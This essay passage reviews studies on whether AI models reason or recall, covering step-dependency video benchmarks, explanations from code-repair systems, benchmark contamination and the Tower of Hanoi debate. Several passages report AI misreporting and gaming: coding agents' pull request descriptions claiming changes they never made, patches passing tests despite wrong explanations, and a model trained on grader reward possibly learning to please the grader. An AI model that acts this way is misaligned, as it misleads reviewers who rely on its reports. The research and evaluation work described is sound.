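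Other mistakes were easier to see. The model wrote that cooling the shortcakes does not depend on preparing the flour mixture, and raters gave this answer a 1. The researchers examined 50 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and found that in 40% of them, as in this example, the model missed that two steps were linked through another step. In another 38%, it missed an effect or a precondition.

Sadana, Lal and Zhou (2025), in *ISO-BENCH*, replaced one of the steps with a picture. Their 764 questions covered cooking, woodworking, car maintenance and other tasks. The best model, o3, scored an F1 of 0.62, while people scored 0.98 on a sample of 200 questions, so the questions were reasonable. Asking for reasons first raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.57 to 0.59. The researchers examined 100 explanations of wrong answers and attributed 62% of the errors to a missed precondition or effect and the rest to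 misreading the picture. This breakdown is accurate only if the explanations show where the model actually went wrong.

### Explaining dependencies in video

A model has a fair chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly without knowing how the steps are linked. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on Causal-Plan-Bench, which has 12 tasks and 1,200 questions about videos, mostly filmed from the point of view of someone working in a kitchen, factory or other setting. In one task, Inter-Step Dependency, the model sees clips of two steps and has to explain how the result of one satisfies a precondition of the other.

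In one example, a person takes the lid off a container and later washes the container. A good answer is that removing the lid uncovers the opening, so the sponge and water can reach the inside. "The person opens the container and then washes it" would only restate the steps.

A model grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 using a rubric with four bands. An answer in the top band (0.75 to 1) must identify a real effect of the earlier step and the key precondition of the later one, and explain how the effect satisfies the precondition. These requirements cover three of the four parts of a good explanation, but not the case in which the fix would fail. The lowest band (0 to 0.25) is for answers that are mostly wrong or give only one side of the dependency, and for those that mention only the order of the steps, an object staying where it was, or general convenience.

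Another task, Strategic Rationale, requires an explanation of why a step is necessary for the overall goal. Under its rubric, "a brief restatement of the question" that reuses phrases from the stated goal cannot earn full credit, and an answer that only describes what the person is doing falls in the lowest band.

The table shows some of the scores, multiplied by 100. Causal Planner is a model that Lu and colleagues trained themselves, starting from Qwen3-VL.

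| Model | Inter-Step Dependency | Strategic Rationale | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.2 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Causal Planner | 40.0 | 43.8 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 36.2 | 27.6 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.4 | 35.2 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.0 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 26.0 | 23.5 | 33.2 |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-4o at explaining why a step is necessary, but only 4 points better at explaining how one step enables another. Each task had 100 questions, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

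GPT-6 Astra's average score of 40 falls in the second-lowest band, which is for answers that get the main dependency right but explain it poorly. It isn't the percentage of answers that were right. The model could have earned this average by giving many answers of that kind, or by mixing good explanations with bad ones. The paper doesn't give the number of answers in each band. Even those numbers wouldn't show how often models restate, because the lowest band also includes wrong answers. Anyone with the answers could count the restatements.

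### How much the video scores show

Lu and colleagues conclude that even the leading models superficially imitate sequences of steps rather than plan. The models' scores alone don't establish this, because a model can score badly for other reasons, such as not seeing what happened in the video. A model that didn't notice the lid coming off could hardly explain why that mattered, even if it understood how to wash a container. When the researchers withheld the visual information, GPT-5.6 Sol's average on the group of three tasks that includes Inter-Step Dependency fell from 33.7 to 14.1. This shows that the model needed the video, but not how often it misread it. Testing models on a written description of the same clips would help to distinguish misreading the video from not understanding the procedure.

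The questions also came from a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which annotated the videos and wrote two million candidate questions with answers. Other models narrowed these down, and then pairs of human experts reviewed 200 for each task and chose the final 100. The experts could reject bad questions, but they could choose only from those that models had written and selected.

GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the open-ended answers. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself much, since it ranked its own answers on Inter-Step Dependency below GPT-4o's. Three experts scored 900 answers from all the models, and their scores correlated well with the grader's (0.835), though the grader's were about 3 points higher on average. The experts and the grader repeatedly disagreed about answers that named the relevant actions but not the change that made the later step possible. Such answers are restatements, so the grader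 may be giving restatements too much credit.

Causal Planner's lead also calls for some caution. The researchers trained it on a million examples made by the same process as the test, though they excluded the test videos. In the last stage of training, on a different group of tasks, they used GPT-5.6 Sol's grades as the reward. Causal Planner may therefore have learned what kind of answer gets high grades, as well as something about physical tasks. On three tests made by other researchers, GPT-6 Astra averaged 60.8 and Causal Planner 57.4.

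Human experts scored 87 on the whole test and 90 on the group that includes Inter-Step Dependency. They were on the team that helped develop the tasks and rubrics, so they knew what a full answer should contain, and other people would probably score lower. Still, the gap of more than 40 points between these experts and GPT-6 Astra seems too large to be explained by familiarity with the rubric alone.

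Someone judging a written repair can avoid the difficulties with video by asking about pairs of steps for which they already know the answer. At least one pair should be consecutive steps that don't depend on each other. For the tyre, the owner could say that the thorn is sticking out of the tread and ask whether the old tube must come out before the thorn does. The tube doesn't have to come out first, because the owner can pull the thorn out from outside with pliers. A model that mistakes order for dependence will probably say that the tube must come out first, and give a reason.

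## Asking why a code change removes a bug

When Microsoft's Copilot coding agent proposed a fix for a bug in the .NET project, the lead developer asked, "what causes us to get into this situation in the first place?" Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury (2025) describe the exchange in *AutoCodeSherpa* and cite a survey in which over 85% of developers thought it important for a debugging tool to give its rationale.

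Software is a good place to test whether models can answer the developer's question. A *patch* is a change to program code meant to remove a bug. For many old bugs, the project's records include the patch the developers accepted and a test that fails until the bug is fixed. A grader can run a model's patch and compare the model's explanation with a cause people have already worked out. Many of the studies use Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of such bugs from real Java projects.

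A *test-passing patch* passes the available tests but may still be wrong. Requiring a patch to match the accepted one can also reject correct fixes, because developers can often fix a bug in several ways.

### One bug and two explanations

The Defects4J bug JacksonCore-8 is in a function that returns stored text. The function checks several places for the text. If the text is in a single segment, the function returns the variable that should hold that segment. But the variable can be *null*, which in Java means it holds nothing, and code that receives null instead of text may crash.

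*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares how two repair systems handled this bug, each using a language model to write a patch and an explanation. One of them, ReInFix, produced a correct patch and explained that the variable might be null and that the function should check for this before returning it. This explanation gives the cause and the change, and readers can easily infer that the check fixes the bug by stopping the function from passing on a null as if it were text.

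The other system, ThinkRepair, explained that the function should not return the segment in this case. That is wrong, because when the text really is in one segment, the function should return it. ThinkRepair's patch was also wrong, but it passed all the available tests.

Both explanations pointed to the same line of code, so a grader who only asked where the bug was would have accepted both. Nguyen Tung and colleagues argue that a developer can take a wrong explanation as a warning not to trust a patch that passes its tests. That works only if the developer can tell the explanation is wrong. Here, the developer could ask what the function ought to return when the segment does hold the text.

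### How often repair systems explain bugs wrongly

Nguyen Tung and colleagues collected 1,756 explanations from three repair systems and had people with several years' experience in programming and program repair label each one. The annotators saw the faulty program, the developers' patch, the system's patch and explanation, and other material such as the bug report. Two annotators labelled each explanation separately, and a third joined the discussion if they disagreed or were unsure. The annotators judged 69.3% of the explanations incorrect.

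| System | Underlying model | Explanations | Incorrect | Incorrect on Defects4J | Incorrect on other bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | CodeLlama 13B | 431 | 87.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| ReInFix | GPT-4o | 711 | 57.1% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| MORepair | CodeLlama 13B | 614 | 70.7% | 79.4% | 63.4% |

The paper is from 2026, but CodeLlama 13B dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so the rates don't describe current models. The rates also depend on more than the model, since ThinkRepair and MORepair use the same model and still differ by 9 percentage points on Defects4J.

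To show how far the annotators agreed, the paper reports Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa was 0.78, which the paper calls "substantial" in the text but "moderate" in its table of interpretations. The choice of word matters little here. If both annotators marked about 69% of explanations incorrect, they would agree 57% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.78 means they actually agreed about 91% of the time. Even if every disagreement had been resolved wrongly in discussion, most of the explanations would still be incorrect.

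A bigger worry is that the annotators could see the system's patch. Someone who has just noticed that a patch is wrong may judge its explanation more harshly. The annotators also spent only about three minutes on each explanation, a short time for an unfamiliar bug, although the developers' patch must have helped.

The annotators could choose only "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure", so the results don't show how many explanations were restatements. One of the paper's examples is a restatement and is also false. The bug, Lang-12, is in a function that makes random strings, optionally from a list of characters that the caller supplies. The function never checks whether that list is empty or null. ThinkRepair instead changed a condition on two numbers, `start` and `end`, so that it applied when either was zero rather than only when both were. Its explanation was that the function checks whether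 both are zero, "but the intended behavior is to check if either one of them is 0."

This explanation merely puts the patch into words. It gives no reason to think anyone intended the condition to work that way, and it doesn't mention anything that goes wrong when the program runs. It is easy to write such a rationale for any patch by saying that the code did the old thing and should have done the new thing.

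ThinkRepair's explanation for a second bug was that a line "is incorrect and will result in a stack overflow for certain inputs". A stack overflow is a crash that usually happens when a function keeps calling itself. This explanation at least predicts a crash, but a reader can't test the prediction without knowing which inputs would cause it.

### Correct patches with wrong explanations

Nguyen Tung and colleagues don't report how often a correct patch comes with a wrong explanation, which people who approve patches would especially like to know. Their supplement breaks the errors down only by system and dataset. Their main aim was to build a tool that detects wrong explanations by questioning the model about altered versions of the program.

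An older study does report the figures. In *Studying and Understanding the Effectiveness and Failures of Conversational LLM-Based Repair*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind early versions of ChatGPT, to fix 53 bugs from Defects4J and analyse what was wrong. They graded the analyses in 249 of these attempts, counting one as fully correct only if it identified the faulty lines, gave the reason for the error, and explained how the error led to the failure.

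| Analysis | Attempts | Correct patches | Share with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66 | 35 | 53% |
| Partly correct | 53 | 3 | 6% |
| Incorrect | 130 | 1 | 1% |

The paper's text gives 25 correct patches out of 66 in the first row, but its table adds up to 35. The table is probably right, because the paper also reports 210 failed repairs, and 249 minus 210 leaves 39 correct patches, which is 35 + 3 + 1. Another sign of carelessness is that the paper gives 27 correct patches in one place and 30 in another for what seem to be the same 180 attempts at the simpler bugs.

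In the table, only 4 of the 39 correct patches came without a fully correct analysis, so this model rarely found a correct patch while misunderstanding the bug. Much more often, it understood the bug but still wrote a wrong patch, which happened in 31 of the 66 cases with a correct analysis. Easy bugs may partly explain the connection between correct analyses and correct patches, since a model is more likely to get both right when the bug is simple.

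The researchers count what they call a "superficial explanation" as partly correct, though it meets none of their three criteria and only describes in general terms how the test failed. Such an explanation restates the problem, like saying that a tyre went flat because it lost air. Counting it as partly correct is odd, because the paper also says that an analysis which meets none of the criteria is incorrect. The researchers don't say how many analyses were superficial, but there were at most 53, about a fifth of the total.

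The more recent *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including GPT-5, on 832 bugs from Defects4J. The models had to write a patch and also do a task that would show whether they understood the bug, such as picking out the tests that exposed it or predicting which lines of code those tests would run. The study did not grade explanations. The models picked exactly the right tests for only 23% to 41% of the bugs.

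Models that did better on these tasks generally wrote better patches, but a model sometimes answered accurately and wrote a patch that failed, or made mistakes about the bug and wrote one that passed the tests. The scoring was strict, since a single wrong line counted as an error, and a programmer can understand a missing null check without being able to list every line that runs. Still, these exceptions are a reason not to infer understanding from a passing test, even with a model much newer than gpt-3.5-turbo.

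Cai and colleagues also examined 812 of the repairs by hand and found that 72.7% were flawed, including some that passed every available test. They attributed 45.9% of the flawed repairs to locating the cause wrongly and 18.5% to a wrong repair strategy.

Sometimes a misleading clue points the model to the wrong cause. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), which attributed about 44% of the failures it analysed to a wrong diagnosis, describes a bug in which a program closed its output too early. The correct fix was to replace the command that closed the output with one that sends any waiting data and leaves the output open. But the failing test happened to be named `leftInputUnclosed`, and the model instead changed the command that closed the input, either deleting it or putting a condition around it.

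### Grading the position, the cause and the change

An explanation can be right about which line contains a bug but wrong about what the problem is, so some researchers grade these parts separately. In *Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs*, Yoshida, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to repair 18 faulty quantum programs and explain each repair. Two of the researchers then judged whether each explanation was right about the *position* (where the bug is), the *cause* (why it occurs) and the *change* (how the patch repairs it).

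They repeated this with four versions of the prompt that gave the model different amounts of information about what happened when the program ran. Depending on the version, GPT-5 was right about the position for 12 to 14 of the 18 programs, the cause for 12 to 14, and the change for only 5 to 9.

GPT-5 scored lower on describing its own patches than on finding the causes of bugs, probably because the researchers judged correctness against the developers' fixed code. If GPT-5 fixed a bug in a different way and described its patch accurately, the explanation could still lose the mark for the change. The results may therefore reflect how GPT-5's patches differed from the developers' more than how well it explained them. The two judges also disagreed on about a fifth of their decisions, for a kappa of only 0.48.

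With the best prompt, at least one of GPT-5's five repair attempts passed the tests for 17 of the 18 programs. The researchers graded only the first of the five explanations, so this figure doesn't show how many of the wrong explanations came with a working patch.

An explanation could give all three parts correctly (the position, the cause and the change) without saying why the change deals with the cause. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) comes closer to testing for that link. One of its six yes-or-no criteria is whether an explanation gives a coherent causal chain from the fault in the code to the observed failure, and another is whether the explanation identifies the right problem.

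Twelve people with a background in software engineering graded 24 explanations by gpt-5-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5, against a short description of the real cause. On average, they passed the explanations 91% of the time for identifying the problem and 78% of the time for the causal chain. They also agreed less about the causal chain, and all twelve gave the same verdict on only 4 of the 24 explanations. The three model graders were more lenient than people on the causal chain, which is what separates an explanation from a restatement, and passed it 88% to 98% of the time.

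The researchers also tested how the material they gave the models affected the explanations. They translated 12 bugs from Defects4J into Python, to make remembered fixes less useful, and tried 93 combinations of material such as the code, the failing test, the error message and the documentation. For two of the three models, the code and the failing test helped most. Adding the documentation made DeepSeek-V3.2's explanations worse on average. Someone who wants to know why a patch works should probably start by giving the model the code and the failing test, rather than everything available.

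Higher-scoring explanations were also followed by more successful repairs. Porbeck and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 its own explanations, each based on three kinds of material. It produced a patch that passed the failing test 89% of the time with the highest-scoring quarter of explanations, 34% with the lowest-scoring quarter, and 50% with no explanation. A bad explanation may therefore be worse than none, perhaps because it leads the model to try to fix the wrong cause. But the lowest-scoring explanations may also have come from the hardest bugs, and the 50% figure is based on only 36 attempts.

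The scores should be read with caution because two of the paper's results don't seem to agree. In the main experiment, explanations that gpt-5-mini wrote with all the material available averaged 1.4 out of 6. In the study with human graders, which used the same model and material, gpt-5-mini as a grader passed such explanations at least 84% of the time on each of four criteria. With those pass rates, the average in the main experiment should have been at least 2.3, even if every explanation of the four bugs left out of the grading study had failed every criterion. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

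### Turning an explanation into a test

Graders could rely less on judgement if they could run an explanation as well as read it. Kang and colleagues built AutoCodeSherpa, a system that uses a language model to turn a bug report into three conditions that a computer can check. The *input condition* describes which inputs trigger the bug, the *infection condition* describes how the program's internal state then goes wrong at a particular line, and the *output condition* describes the visible failure.

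One of their examples is a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had defined two functions, and the expected results suggest that $f$ squares a number and $g$ doubles it. When the user asked for the numerical value of $f(g(2))$, SymPy returned the expression unchanged instead of 16. AutoCodeSherpa's input condition replaced the 2 with a range of whole numbers, and its output condition was that SymPy returned an expression instead of a number. The infection condition was that the argument of a function was itself a function. The faulty line couldn't handle such an argument, and the resulting error triggered error-handling code that shouldn't have run.

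If this explanation is right, $f(g(3))$ should fail in the same way, and the internal state should look wrong whenever the bug occurs and normal when it doesn't. AutoCodeSherpa checks these predictions by running the program on many inputs, and revises any condition that doesn't fit the results. An explanation that only restated the bug, such as "SymPy fails to evaluate the expression", would be obviously incomplete, because it would supply an output condition but no infection condition.

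Kang and colleagues tested the system on 500 reported issues from Python projects, using gpt-5-mini. It produced input and output conditions for 433 of them. The input conditions were correct in 85.7% of these cases, the output conditions in 79.0%, and both in 73.4%. The system produced infection conditions, the part of the explanation closest to a causal link, for only 289 of the 500 issues, and 79.7% of those were correct.

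The researchers then used the input and output conditions to check 396 patches by another coding agent. They rejected a patch if the failure still occurred after it was applied. This check rejected 105 of the 245 incorrect patches and 19 of the 151 correct ones. The better of two rival methods caught 47 of the incorrect patches.

The other 140 incorrect patches went undetected. In 53 cases, the test checked only that an error message had gone away, so any patch that suppressed the message would pass. In another 51, the bug report described what went wrong but not exactly what the program should have done. So an explanation can be right about when a bug occurs and still not be enough to recognise a proper fix.

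Cai and colleagues point out that when the same model writes both the patch and the test, it can misunderstand what the program should do and write a test that its wrong patch passes. Passing the test would then show only that the model had made the same mistake twice. Cai and colleagues therefore also ran the models' tests on the version that the developers had fixed, which exists for old bugs but not for new ones.

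### What coding agents write about their own fixes

Coding agents now submit patches to real projects as *pull requests*, proposed changes with a written description for the reviewer. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found that the description badly mismatched the code in 1.7% of them, and in 2.1% of bug fixes. They also classified mismatched descriptions by hand, including milder cases, and found that the most common fault was claiming changes the agent had not made.

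These low rates come from a rough automatic score based on whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, and whether the wording suits the type of task. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the score flagged only 55% of the descriptions it should have, so the true rates could be higher. The score also doesn't check whether the description gives the right cause.

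Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared how well agents and people describe code changes. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, agents scored slightly higher than people for descriptions of individual changes (0.72 against 0.68) and slightly lower for summaries of whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88). Agents therefore seem to describe their changes about as well as people do, but a good restatement of a change can score as high on this kind of measure as an explanation of it.

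A longer description doesn't necessarily explain more, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for slow code, found that OpenAI's Codex typically wrote 39 words about a fix and Copilot wrote 393. It compares two accepted fixes, one from each agent, that both made a program store a result instead of recalculating it. The descriptions differed in length mainly because each agent followed its usual template.

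None of these three studies reports how often the agents named the real cause of a bug. ThinkRepair's explanation of Lang-12 would probably score well on their measures, because it accurately describes the condition that the patch changed. A reviewer who knew that an empty list of characters caused the bug could check the explanation just by asking how the new condition helps when the list is empty.

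## Checking whether the answer was recalled

Many of the bugs researchers use to test models are years old, so the accepted patches are public, often with a discussion of the cause. Any of this may be in a model's training data, so a model could give the right patch and the right explanation by remembering both.

Researchers call a test *contaminated* when its problems or answers appear in the training data. SWE-bench Verified, which many developers have used to compare coding models, is at risk. According to Epoch AI, its 500 bug fixes come from just twelve popular Python repositories (collections of a project's files). A high score might mean that a model can fix bugs or that it has seen these particular fixes.

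### What a model can remember

Suppose the owner of the flat tyre says that the hole is on the inner side of the tube, facing the wheel. A model might repeat a repair guide's advice about thorns word for word, which is verbatim memory. Or it might adapt the answer from a similar case it recalls, such as a forum post about a tyre that went flat every night. Either way, it would probably make the mistake of blaming a thorn.

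But the model might also remember a general procedure of checking what was touching the tube at the hole. For this tube, that procedure leads to a spoke end. The model would still be recalling something, but it would draw its conclusion from the facts about this tube.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the sources of two models' answers in their training data. Ideally, they would remove one passage, retrain the model, and measure how the probability of its answer changed. Doing that for millions of passages is impractical, so they used a mathematical approximation to estimate how much each of 5 million passages influenced each answer.

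They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential passages 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the maths questions, it appeared there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in less influential passages.

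The most influential passages for the maths questions often showed how to do the kind of calculation required. For all 20 questions where the larger model calculated the slope of a line, the 100 most influential passages included some with the formula or a program for it. A passage that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different.

The problems were easy. The researchers also looked at only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed passages that contained the answers. They think this is unlikely, but claim only that models can work this way in principle and accept that models retrieve answers in other cases.

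Applying a remembered formula to new numbers counts as reasoning under the working definition, because changing the points changes the slope accordingly. Learning the formula from text shouldn't disqualify it, since students learn formulas that way too. But the choice of procedure must also depend on the facts, and a model that looks for a thorn wherever the hole is hasn't learned when to use that procedure.

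### Withholding information the answer needs

One way to detect a remembered answer is to withhold information that a person would need to work it out. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the text of a bug report and the name of the repository, and asked which file contained the bug. The models couldn't see the code or a list of the files. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

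That figure overstates how many bugs o3 remembered. Some reports mention the file, and someone who knows a library well can often guess where a feature is. The researchers therefore tried other sets of bugs, and also calculated the scores without reports that contained file paths or import statements (lines of code that name other files). These are o3's results, from the paper's charts:

| Source of the bug reports | All reports | Reports without paths or import statements |
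|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same repositories | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python repositories | 55% | 47% |

The paper's text doesn't quite match its charts. For instance, according to the text, no model scored above 53% on the other repositories, but the chart shows o3 at 55% and Claude 4 Opus at 56%.

o3 could name the file for about half of the bugs in other projects, so general familiarity with popular code could account for much of its 76% score. The 17-point drop from SWE-bench Verified to newer issues from the same repositories is better evidence that it remembered particular bugs, although the newer bugs may have been harder to locate.

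Liang and colleagues also tested whether models had memorized the fixes verbatim. They showed models only the lines of code just before each fix and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one piece of the fix exactly for 31.6% of the bugs, and o3-mini did so for 11.7%. Some pieces may have been short enough to guess, and the researchers didn't run this test on newer bugs for comparison.

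In another test, the researchers deleted functions from files and had models rewrite them, then compared results on SWE-bench Verified with results on newer issues from the same repositories. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% of the five-token sequences it wrote on SWE-bench Verified also appeared in the real function, compared with 18.2% on the newer issues. This gap is hard to explain unless the model had at least partly memorized the benchmark's fixes.

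A model that answers correctly without the necessary information must have already known or guessed something. But this doesn't show that it would rely on memory if it could read the code. A wrong answer doesn't rule out memory either, because seeing the code might prompt the model to recall the fix.

### Changing the names

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, let models see the code but disguised it. They reworded the bug reports and changed the names of files and functions, so that `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered the code within files and rewrote the code near each bug so that it looked different but behaved the same. The bugs and the tests for a successful fix stayed the same.

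| Model | Original | Names changed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |

The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs that each model fixed. The researchers tested Gemini on only the 300 bugs that models seemed most likely to have memorised. Rewording the reports didn't change the scores of two of the models and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points, so the models weren't relying much on the exact wording.

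The drop after renaming is harder to interpret, because names also carry meaning. A programmer who had never seen `QuerySet` could guess that it holds the results of a query, but `LedgerSuite` suggests a connection to accounts. Some fixes may therefore have been lost because the new names were misleading, rather than because renaming prevented recall.

Chen and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the disguise itself makes bugs harder to fix. They tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues that appeared after its release, and it fixed 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their view, but the evidence is thin. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lost the same model about a quarter of its successes. A similar loss here would have been about five issues, which chance could hide in such a small set. They also didn't repeat this check with the other models.

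Agents still solved most of the same problems when the names in the code were changed. In one case, an agent found the same fix for a bug in Django, a web framework, with both versions of the code. It took 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones. The familiar names seem to have helped it find the right place quickly, but it could fix the bug without them.

Even then, the agent may have remembered the idea behind the fix, which was to check whether a method already exists before adding it. Changing the names doesn't hide that idea. In a preliminary test, the models had no access to the code, but each gave details missing from its prompt, such as the affected file or the logic of the fix, for more than 65% of the bugs. Each recalled parts of the actual patch or its tests for more than 18% of the bugs.

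### Making a familiar puzzle longer

Another option is to change the numbers in a problem so that a remembered solution no longer fits. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with four puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 8 disks take 255.

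The Apple researchers tested reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Claude was nearly perfect with 5 disks. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reads the charts as showing less than 80% accuracy with 7 disks and almost no success with 8.

Claude's results on two puzzles hint at recall. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Claude failed this puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, yet it could make about 100 correct moves in a large Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models may rarely have seen them in training.

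The researchers also put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Iman Mirzadeh, who co-wrote the paper, told Marcus that the models' process is therefore "not logical and intelligent". But Marcus points out that code for this puzzle is widely available online, so the models probably knew the algorithm already. The experiment suggests that they couldn't apply it reliably for hundreds of moves, whether they remembered it or had just read it.

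#### Objections to the puzzle experiments

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution when the boat holds three people, yet the researchers counted every unsolved puzzle as a failure. This objection is decisive for those puzzles, but the three-pair puzzle that Claude failed can be solved.

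Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, so a long solution doesn't always make a model fail. It had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

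Lawsen's other main objection is that the models understood the Tower of Hanoi but cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But by Lawsen's own corrected estimate, the limit on answer length left room for at least 12 disks, and the models collapsed well before that. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models worked on the same puzzle under a lower limit and never reached it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around 8 disks.

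Small slips might seem a better explanation, since a long solution offers more chances to make one. If a model gets each move right with probability $s$, its chance of a perfect solution is:

$$P = s^{\,2^n - 1}$$

Going from 7 disks to 8 roughly doubles the number of moves, from 127 to 255. If a model makes errors at a steady rate per move, this should roughly square its success rate, so a model that solves 7 disks 70% of the time should solve 8 about 49% of the time. Claude's success rate fell almost to zero, so a steady error rate can't be the whole explanation.

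Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They did very well, although he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could produce the algorithm, but it gives little evidence about whether they recalled it, because the program is a standard exercise that they could have memorised.

The collapse doesn't prove that the models memorised the shorter solutions either. Marcus concedes that many people make mistakes with 8 disks. Nobody would conclude from those mistakes that they had memorised the 7-disk solution. He adds that people often fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't excuse a computer. That is a fair criticism of the models' reliability, but it doesn't show whether they recalled their correct moves or worked them out.

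All of these models date from 2025. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls the Apple results "wrong" and blames a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He says models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". OpenAI makes those models, and the article gives no test results to support his claim, but he may well be right. The collapse shouldn't be taken as a fact about current models unless someone finds it in them.

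If newer models solve these puzzles, it may be because their developers trained them on long solutions after the paper attracted so much attention. A fairer test now would change the rules slightly, for instance by forbidding direct moves between two of the pegs, so that the usual list of moves wouldn't work. Since variations like this are also known, the tester would have to choose one that is hard to look up.

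### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A model can also get a new problem right with the wrong rule. Quanta Magazine describes research by Melanie Mitchell at the Santa Fe Institute, which found that reasoning models could do very well on visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". In these analogy-like puzzles, the solver has to work out how one picture relates to another and apply the same relationship to a new picture.

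For example, suppose each picture contains several shapes and the intended rule is to keep the largest one. If the largest shape in every example is red, a model that always keeps the red shape will get the right answer. Someone who marks only the answers can't tell the two rules apart. Asking the model for its rule may reveal the shortcut. Testing it on a new picture in which the largest shape is blue will also reveal it.

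Ruling out recall isn't enough to establish reasoning. This model didn't need to have seen the puzzle before, because its answer depends on an irrelevant fact about the picture. Similarly, a model that recommends a new tube for every flat tyre will often be right, but its rule would fail if a sharp spoke end had caused the puncture.

A stated rule isn't conclusive either, because the model may write "keep the largest shape" even though it chose by colour. The blue shape is the safer check because it tests what the model does.

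### Problems that nobody has solved

An answer that nobody knows can't be in the training data. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, for a given number of points on a flat surface. Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved this famous problem in May 2026, in a single attempt.

This is much stronger evidence that the model didn't recall the answer than a high score on an old benchmark would be. A supposedly unsolved problem might have a solution in some overlooked paper, but that seems unlikely for one this famous. The model could still have remembered the methods it used, as mathematicians do. Subbarao Kambhampati, who thinks models mostly do something closer to retrieval than to reasoning, accepts the result and disputes only the explanation.

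OpenAI hasn't released the original chain of thought, so outsiders have little evidence of how the model found the proof. It published a summary that two human experts rewrote with help from another OpenAI model. A single success also doesn't show how often the model would solve other open problems.

Some results that sound similar are weaker evidence. Quanta Magazine also mentions that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to "rediscover or improve" solutions to 67 problems. The improved solutions are new, but the AI could have recalled the rediscovered ones from its training data. Problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where reasoning models have reached gold-medal standard, fall in between. They are new to the contestants, but the people who set them know the solutions, and many can be solved with methods from earlier competitions.

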